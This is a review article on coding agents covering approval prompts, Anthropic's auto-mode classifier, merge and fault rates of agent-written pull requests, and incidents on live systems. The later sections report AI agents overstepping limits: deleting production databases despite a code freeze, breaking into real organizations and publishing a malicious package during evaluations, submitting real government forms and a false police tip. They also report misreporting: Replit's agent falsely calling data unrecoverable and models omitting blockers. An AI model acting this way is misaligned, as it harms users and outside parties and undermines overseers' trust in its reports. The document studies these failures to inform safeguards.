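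Knowing the risks of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers review their actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who reported none, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also approved most kinds of action without close review more often than others did. These are associations in a volunteer sample. Approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable, but developers who gave agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards.

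Reading approval prompts more closely would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

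### An automated check instead of a prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each tool call for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment, and decides whether to allow or block it. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

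The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they caught only six that it let through. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence that it can resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

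Many users had already given up most of the protection of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks, and by June half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. For these users, the check restores some review before the agent acts, though software does the reviewing rather than a person.

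Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a general assistant rather than a coding agent. Participants supervised the assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank activity to help plan a trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on those actions as they came up. The rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated review.

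### When agents stop to ask

An agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches. In 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, in 13% it wanted to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

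Unlike Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). The difference may come partly from definitions, because Anthropic counts stops for passwords and test results, which are not normally requests for clarification. The two studies also covered different developers. Anthropic's finding that agents stop more often than users interrupt them is therefore uncertain.

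Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it might be wrong, but not that it asks at the right moments. An agent could ask which shade of blue to use for a button, then choose a database to overwrite without asking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 turns need a question, and an agent asks in 60. If only 20 of its questions fall in the 50 turns that needed one, it has missed 30 of those turns and asked 40 unnecessary questions, even though it asked more often than needed overall.

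To measure whether agents ask questions at the right time, researchers would have to decide independently which turns needed one. Anthropic did not do this, and acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong points. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before acting, may also affect how often it asks. The frequent complaints about misunderstood tasks suggest that agents fail to ask many useful questions, although a clear request can also lead to a faulty result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

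### Who directs agents well

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to about ten actions.

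Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, not their general programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notice when the script mishandles the end of the month. A prompt typically led to about five actions in novice sessions, compared with 12 in expert sessions.

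Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success when Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the session contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deeper expertise added little.

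The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the task, but Claude drew both ratings from the same transcript. One sign of expertise it used was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

A background in programming made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to directing other people's work, or just because they are more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they asked.

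## What happens to agent-written code at review and afterwards?

Anthropic's study of expertise tracked each session to its end but not what happened to the code afterwards. Other researchers have followed agents' pull requests through review and, in some cases, for months after the merge. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, merge most of these pull requests. But they merge many without recorded discussion and reject many for reasons unrelated to the code, so acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality. Studies that track the code after the merge find modest differences between agents' code and people's, with conflicting results on which is better.

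### How often maintainers merge agents' work

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code in its first two months with 567 matched ones that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others went in without further changes. Overall, therefore, about 46% of the Claude Code pull requests were merged as submitted, compared with 53% of the others. When developers revised Claude Code's work before merging, bug fixes were the most common change, followed by documentation updates.

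Most of the 2026 studies use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates for five agents in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) breaks down acceptance rates by type of task.

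| Agent | All types of task | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 61% | 38% | 42% |

The figures for all types of task come from Nakashima and colleagues, who left out pull requests that were still open. Rahman and colleagues counted those as not accepted, so their figures for individual task types are lower. Nakashima and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 82.6% of pull requests with no agent label, a rate only Codex exceeded. Maintainers accepted documentation changes most readily, perhaps because an error in documentation cannot break the program. They accepted changes intended to make a program faster much less often, approving 68% of those from Codex and 27% from Copilot.

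These figures are also somewhat dated. The pull requests run from the last days of 2024 through July 2025. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of them and Claude Code just over 1%, but Claude Code now accounts for most of the marks left by agents on public GitHub.

The ranking of the agents partly reflects how developers use them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to improve a program's performance. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally submit under the account of the developer who runs them, and that developer also made between 81% and 95% of the merges. Copilot and Devin submit under their own accounts, so another account has to merge their work. Copilot also opens a draft pull request while it is still working, whereas a developer can check Codex's result and discard it before a pull request is opened, so some of Codex's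 failures may never have become pull requests.

Maintainers merged 57% of the performance fixes that had reached a decision, but the rate varied widely with how often the project had merged agents' earlier pull requests. It was 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of them and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. Qi and colleagues detected no such difference between kinds of inefficiency, or between fixes that changed tests and fixes that didn't. Maintainers may be deciding by habit, but projects that rarely merge agents' work may also have code that agents handle badly, or higher standards for everyone.

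The content of a fix did matter in one respect, as merged fixes replaced or removed more existing code, while rejected ones more often added to it. Qi and colleagues also gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and hid the outcomes. The judge preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. So maintainers do seem to respond to aspects of quality that simple measures of a change don't capture.

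Projects differ so much that comparing agents with people within a single project can reverse the overall result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers almost 240,000 pull requests to the files that set up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 78.9% of people's pull requests, 76.3% of those with a disclosed agent and 87.4% of those with an undisclosed one. Within the same repository, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents.

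Suppose one project merges 95% of submissions and another merges 60%. An agent that submits mostly to the first will have a higher overall merge rate than people who submit mostly to the second, even if it does slightly worse than people within each project. Watanabe and colleagues also compared changes within projects and found a gap of seven points, which lies between the two figures for infrastructure code. The larger gap for disclosed agents could come from prejudice against work marked as an agent's, but the changes on which developers disclose an agent may also differ in kind from those on which they don't.

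### Why a rejection is weak evidence of a mistake

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests. In 35.7% of cases they found clear signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because someone else had already made the change or nobody had responded for a long time. In the other 33.1%, no reason was visible.

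Maintainers had rejected about 37% of the pull requests in the dataset this sample came from. The agents failed in about 13% of all pull requests if only the clear failures were their fault, or about 25% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure. Both figures are well below the rejection rate, but they exclude faulty work that maintainers merged.

An agent's rejection rate can be a misleading measure of how often it fails. Maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's, but only 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Clear failures therefore made up about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of all Codex's. Failures among the unexplained rejections could reverse that order, so the data doesn't show which agent failed more often.

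Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, which explains some of its rejections. In the sample Nakashima and colleagues read, inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections and under 4% of any other agent's. Some rejected pull requests were never meant to be merged. For example, one developer opened a pull request only to see how Copilot would handle the task.

Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 68% of the rejections they examined, about twice the share in Peralta and colleagues' sample. Nakashima's team relied on the review discussion, whereas Peralta's team also used test results and other traces, and excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Unexplained rejections are also common for people's work, with maintainers giving no reason for 62% of the rejected pull requests without an agent label.

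Many unexplained rejections may still have been deserved. Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, four achieved less than half, and 13 achieved none of it. One fix to a calendar program made it 25% slower and made it return only half of the available time slots in one time zone. The test was a small pilot, and an AI agent had to create the task used to measure speed for most of the fixes. But it suggests that the true failure rate is higher than the 13% based on visible evidence alone.

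### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

A merge would be good evidence if someone had checked the code carefully first, but often nothing shows that anyone did. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests, and none on 98.2% of Codex's. Some of these pull requests may still have been properly reviewed, since a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment.

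The speed of some merges makes that less likely. Of the 306 performance fixes that developers opened with their own agents and then merged themselves, they merged 209 within an hour, nearly always without writing a comment. In one case, Codex changed an audio program so that it would store a recording's frequencies instead of recalculating them whenever the user zoomed in. The project's owner merged the 19 lines after four minutes. Qi and colleagues noticed that the new code never saves the reference it needs to compare with the decoded audio, so the program still recalculates the frequencies every time it draws them from decoded audio.

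They then tested 30 merged fixes by running each program before and after the change, at three sizes of workload. Eighteen fixes delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller speedup, and nine brought no reliable gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled some inputs that the project's tests did not cover, though some of these changes may be harmless. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could run without a network or a database, so 18 in 30 is not an estimate of the success rate for all merged fixes.

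A merge also doesn't show that the agent did the work alone. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had taken part in 15.4%. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer changed the code directly. Reviewers took part in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. Watanabe and colleagues found later changes in 45.1% of merged pull requests, but they counted all revisions, including those by the developer who had opened the pull request.

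### A company that doubled its pull requests

Open-source projects can leave a pull request waiting for weeks, but a company usually wants its developers' work merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

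At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first and continued to rise as developers used AI more. Their main estimate is that AI had increased output by 46% by April 2026. The rest of the rise coincided with company-wide changes whose effects the researchers could not separate from those of AI. The estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

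He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. It would probably have shrunk if engineers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces, which is an easy way to meet a target for pull requests. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was large only in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

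The number of pull requests at the company tripled, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment in review fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

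Human reviewers sometimes draw on knowledge of the project that isn't in the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% named existing code elsewhere in the project. In one case, a reviewer told an agent writing documentation that users more often needed a different function, in a file the agent had not touched. Automated reviewers might also be able to use such knowledge, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

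Lighter human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden decline, though they cannot rule out slower damage. Their data does not capture failures that customers experienced or code that has become harder to change.

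The number of reversals can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. Reversals per developer rose by about 40%, while pull requests per developer rose by about 80%. Bug fixes rose faster than either, to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, so He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper limit for other companies.

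### When review does not speed up

The company's experience is an example of a bottleneck, a slow step that limits a whole process. Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week, each change takes an hour to review, and the reviewers have 50 hours a week. The team merges all 40. With agents, it writes 112 changes a week, an increase of 180%. The reviewers still have 50 hours, so the team can merge at most 50 changes, or 25% more than before. The other 62 have to wait, and after four weeks there are 248 in the queue. If the agents became twice as fast, the team could still merge at most 50 changes a week.

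The reviewers could review all 112 changes by spending no more than 27 minutes on each. But DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request among its customers also grew, from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. If the team's changes grew as much, a reviewer who used to have an hour for 44 lines would have 27 minutes for 72. If reviewers don't shorten their reviews, the team has to add reviewers, automate part of the review or merge some changes without review. The company that He and colleagues studied relied mostly on automation.

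*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code becomes finished software. The study, working paper 35275 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were already using AI privately.

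The gains shrank at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. The figures below show the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
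| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in coding activity, measured in commits, led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review and coordination. In this model, extra code is of limited use without more of that effort.

The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, close to that case. At this value, if a stage receives *A* times as much work as before and people there put in no extra effort, its output grows by a factor of (*θA*^−3 + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3). Here *θ* measures how much the stage depends on incoming work. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in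 incoming work initially raises output by 0.5%.

If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the incoming code would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Faster coding tools would therefore add little unless tools or people also sped up the later stages.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove that review is the slow step, because Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long review took. Agents may also write longer code for the same function, or save their work more often, which would increase lines and commits without bringing a release closer. But this cannot easily explain why there were 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases. Developers may open more pull requests for each release, or need time to decide what to build and to prepare it for users.

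Released software may also have few users. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new applications rose in most of these marketplaces from mid-2025, especially at Apple and Chrome, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The additional applications may be low quality, or people may not have discovered them yet. The marketplaces leave out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

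### Faults after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) is one of the better comparisons of faults because it compares agents' and people's merged pull requests within the same repositories and months. The researchers looked for later pull requests that fixed something in the same files within 30 days. An AI judge, which they checked against human ratings, then decided whether each fix corrected the original change or something unrelated. Of the agents' merged pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a later fix in the same files, but only 4.5% had one that corrected the agent's own change.

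In the period the two groups shared, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is large, but it amounts to about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges. The figures exclude faults that nobody noticed or repaired within a month, so the real number of faults is probably higher for both groups.

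The same agent that had made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. Even when an agent opened the fix, a developer may have found the fault and told the agent to repair it.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, which are commits that undo earlier work, in the 90 days after a merge, and its results were more favorable for some agents. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ detectably from people. Codex is the most reliable agent by this measure, but in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data its merged pull requests needed corrections more often than any other agent's.

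Kraishan's revert rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. He searched for commits described as reverts in the file that each pull request had changed most, so he could have counted reverts of other people's changes to that file. Also, the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while many of Codex's came from others. If those other projects were less active and their developers reverted less of everything, Codex would look better than people for that reason alone, much as undisclosed agents did in the comparison of merge rates. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same repositories, which makes their evidence stronger, though it covers only 74 agent merges that needed a fix. Neither study measures how much harm a fault did before someone corrected it, which matters most when the code runs on a live system.

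### Security flaws and maintenance

Kraishan also searched 8,933 pull requests for security smells, patterns in code that often indicate a vulnerability. A typical example is a password written directly into the program, where anyone who can read the code can copy it. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's. Passwords and similar secrets appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

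Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change is more likely to contain a smell. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. The search also covered only three programming languages and could detect only fixed patterns. It would miss a page that shows one customer's invoices to another because the agent left out the check on who was asking.

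This result looks much better than an older one that Kraishan cites, in which about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in security-related tests were vulnerable. The two figures don't show how much agents have improved, because the earlier researchers chose tasks where mistakes were likely, tested an early version of Copilot that only completed code, and examined its suggestions before any developer could reject them. The comparison does suggest that a test of difficult cases is a poor guide to the average merged change.

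Evidence on how much maintenance agents' code needs is also mixed. Kraishan counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most and found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people. When the count was divided by the size of the original change, the median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's pull requests were also about ten times as long, which lowers its rate.

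Why developers change code also matters more than how often they change it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which developers modified agents' code less often than people's. When they did modify agents' code, it was more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study that used automated code analysis to identify problems agents had introduced, 22.7% of which were still in the latest version of the project. Some of these problems may never affect a user, but they can make later changes slower or riskier.

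Such costs can take longer to appear than the 14 to 90 days over which these studies looked for faults. Some of the researchers who studied the company that doubled its pull requests had earlier examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up briefly, but the code became more complex over the long term. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it.

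## What goes wrong when coding agents can act on live systems?

A live, or production, system is one that real users depend on, unlike a test system, which developers can break without consequences. Every fault that researchers traced to an agent's pull request was in code that somebody could have read before it ran. When an agent runs commands on a live system, nobody gets that chance, because each command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it.

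An agent working on the booking website might write a command that deletes every booking so that its tests start with an empty database. If the command is in a pull request, a reviewer could reject it. But if the agent has the password to the live database and runs the command itself, the bookings are gone before anyone reads it. The damage is also harder to undo. A team can usually reverse a bad merge quickly because the repository keeps earlier versions of the code, but it can recover deleted bookings only if somebody has kept a copy.

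### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where people build and run programs by describing what they want to an agent. NDTV reports that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it for 12 days in July 2025. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent could still reach the production database and deleted the data.

The agent then misreported the damage. In posts on X that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the system, and had reported destroying every version of the database. The rollback worked anyway. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and adds that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covers database changes.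 If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have recovered the data.

When asked to explain itself, the agent rated its mistake at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This account is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

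Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the cause differently. Lemkin wrote that the agent had gone "rogue" and asked how anyone could use a tool that ignores all orders. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible, which puts the fault in the product's design. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Masad's points to a better remedy. Denying the agent access to the live database prevents a deletion even if the agent ignores a freeze.

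Over the following weekend, Replit started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without letting it change any code. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

### Data losses in 2026

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS, along with the backups. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it came across a credential in the code and used it to reach the database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also says that deleting the database took nine seconds. Both accounts are secondhand, and Mallett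 wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator.

If Smith's account is right, the agent could access the live database without anyone at PocketOS deciding to allow it. The credential was in files the agent needed to read for its work. Every password and key an agent can find therefore adds to its access, which may be far broader than its user has in mind.

An agent can also have the right permissions for a task but use them in the wrong place. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database in July after mistaking it for a test one. The agent admitted the mistake, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov uses the incident to warn developers about the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

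The most detailed account of such a mix-up comes from a developer who analyzed historical data on stock options. In September 2026, the developer gave Claude Code 11 repairs, telling it to copy the relevant files and work only on the copies. Ten of the repairs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files.

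A coding agent wrote a script to delete an old test copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the script had some protection against deleting linked folders, but it did not cover folders nested further down. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy, and the other 48,218 were live.

Unlike Replit's agent, Claude Code immediately and accurately described the damage, in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read it. By then the script had also destroyed the project's Git history, which normally lets developers recover earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were lost, and the developer had no copy on GitHub or any other remote service.

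This account relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Most commenters blamed the developer, who admitted not using GitHub properly. A remote copy would probably have saved most of the work, but it would not have prevented the deletion. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, but the agent misjudged which files were copies and deleted the originals.

### Tests that reached real systems

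In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not in customers' use of Claude. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and they ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

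Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

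Anthropic changed its explanation of these incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what it wrote. Anthropic now also blames the models' recklessness about possible harm and their biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

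The strongest evidence for the new explanation comes from reruns. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, treated the company as real but within the scope of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often once Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of its reruns.

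In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were right, the result may not predict what they would do on a real system.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins, but agents can delete the wrong thing without hostile instructions. They have misjudged their surroundings during ordinary work, as Opus 5 did with the live database.

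In October, Anthropic disclosed a broader set of cases from its evaluations and internal use, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives many of the details. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model ran its own commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee.

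Other cases involved agents submitting forms. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms.

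Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic's view that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is much harsher. Anthropic's description fits most of the known effects, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. The police still objected to an AI system posing as someone who knew about a homicide. They also called the delay in reporting the incident unacceptable. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28.

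OpenAI reports similar incidents in which several of its models gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards.

### Obstacles that agents don't report

A supervisor who was not watching an agent relies heavily on its report of what it did. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes acted without permission in tests and failed to disclose its actions accurately.

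OpenAI released the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception", though an omission can mislead people whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

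A developer might ask an agent to update a payment program and run its 200 tests. A missing file prevents the 30 tests that cover refunds from starting. If the agent reports that the tests pass, that is true of the 170 that ran, but the developer will release a program whose refunds nobody has checked. The developer could discover the gap by reading the full session log, but people delegate work so they don't have to do that.

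Omissions also make an agent's other reports less useful. Suppose obstacles leave ten of an agent's 100 tasks incomplete. If the agent mentions all ten, the developer can look into those and accept the other 90. If it mentions only five, the other 95 reports look equally good, and the developer has to check all of them to find the five incomplete tasks. Replit's agent made the opposite error when it reported that the data could not be recovered. That claim alarmed Lemkin enough that he tested it, whereas a report that omits an obstacle gives the developer no reason to look further.

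OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the similar scores on the other tests because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. On that view, an unchanged score would mean that developers are losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, which supports his expectation that the tests will become more misleading.

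### Safeguards

The most dependable safeguard is to give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that writes a sales report needs to read the database but not change it, and a read-only account prevents the agent from deleting data from it even if the agent decides to. Developers must also keep other credentials out of the files an agent can read, as the PocketOS case shows. Willison prefers limiting access to relying on an automated check of each action, and wants to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm.

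Separate test systems protect against an agent that misreads its surroundings only if they are actually isolated. The options developer had asked the agent to work on copies, but the copies contained links to the originals. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, dropped some tests that used public websites and rebuilt others to run offline.

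Isolating an agent doesn't help when its task requires a live system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

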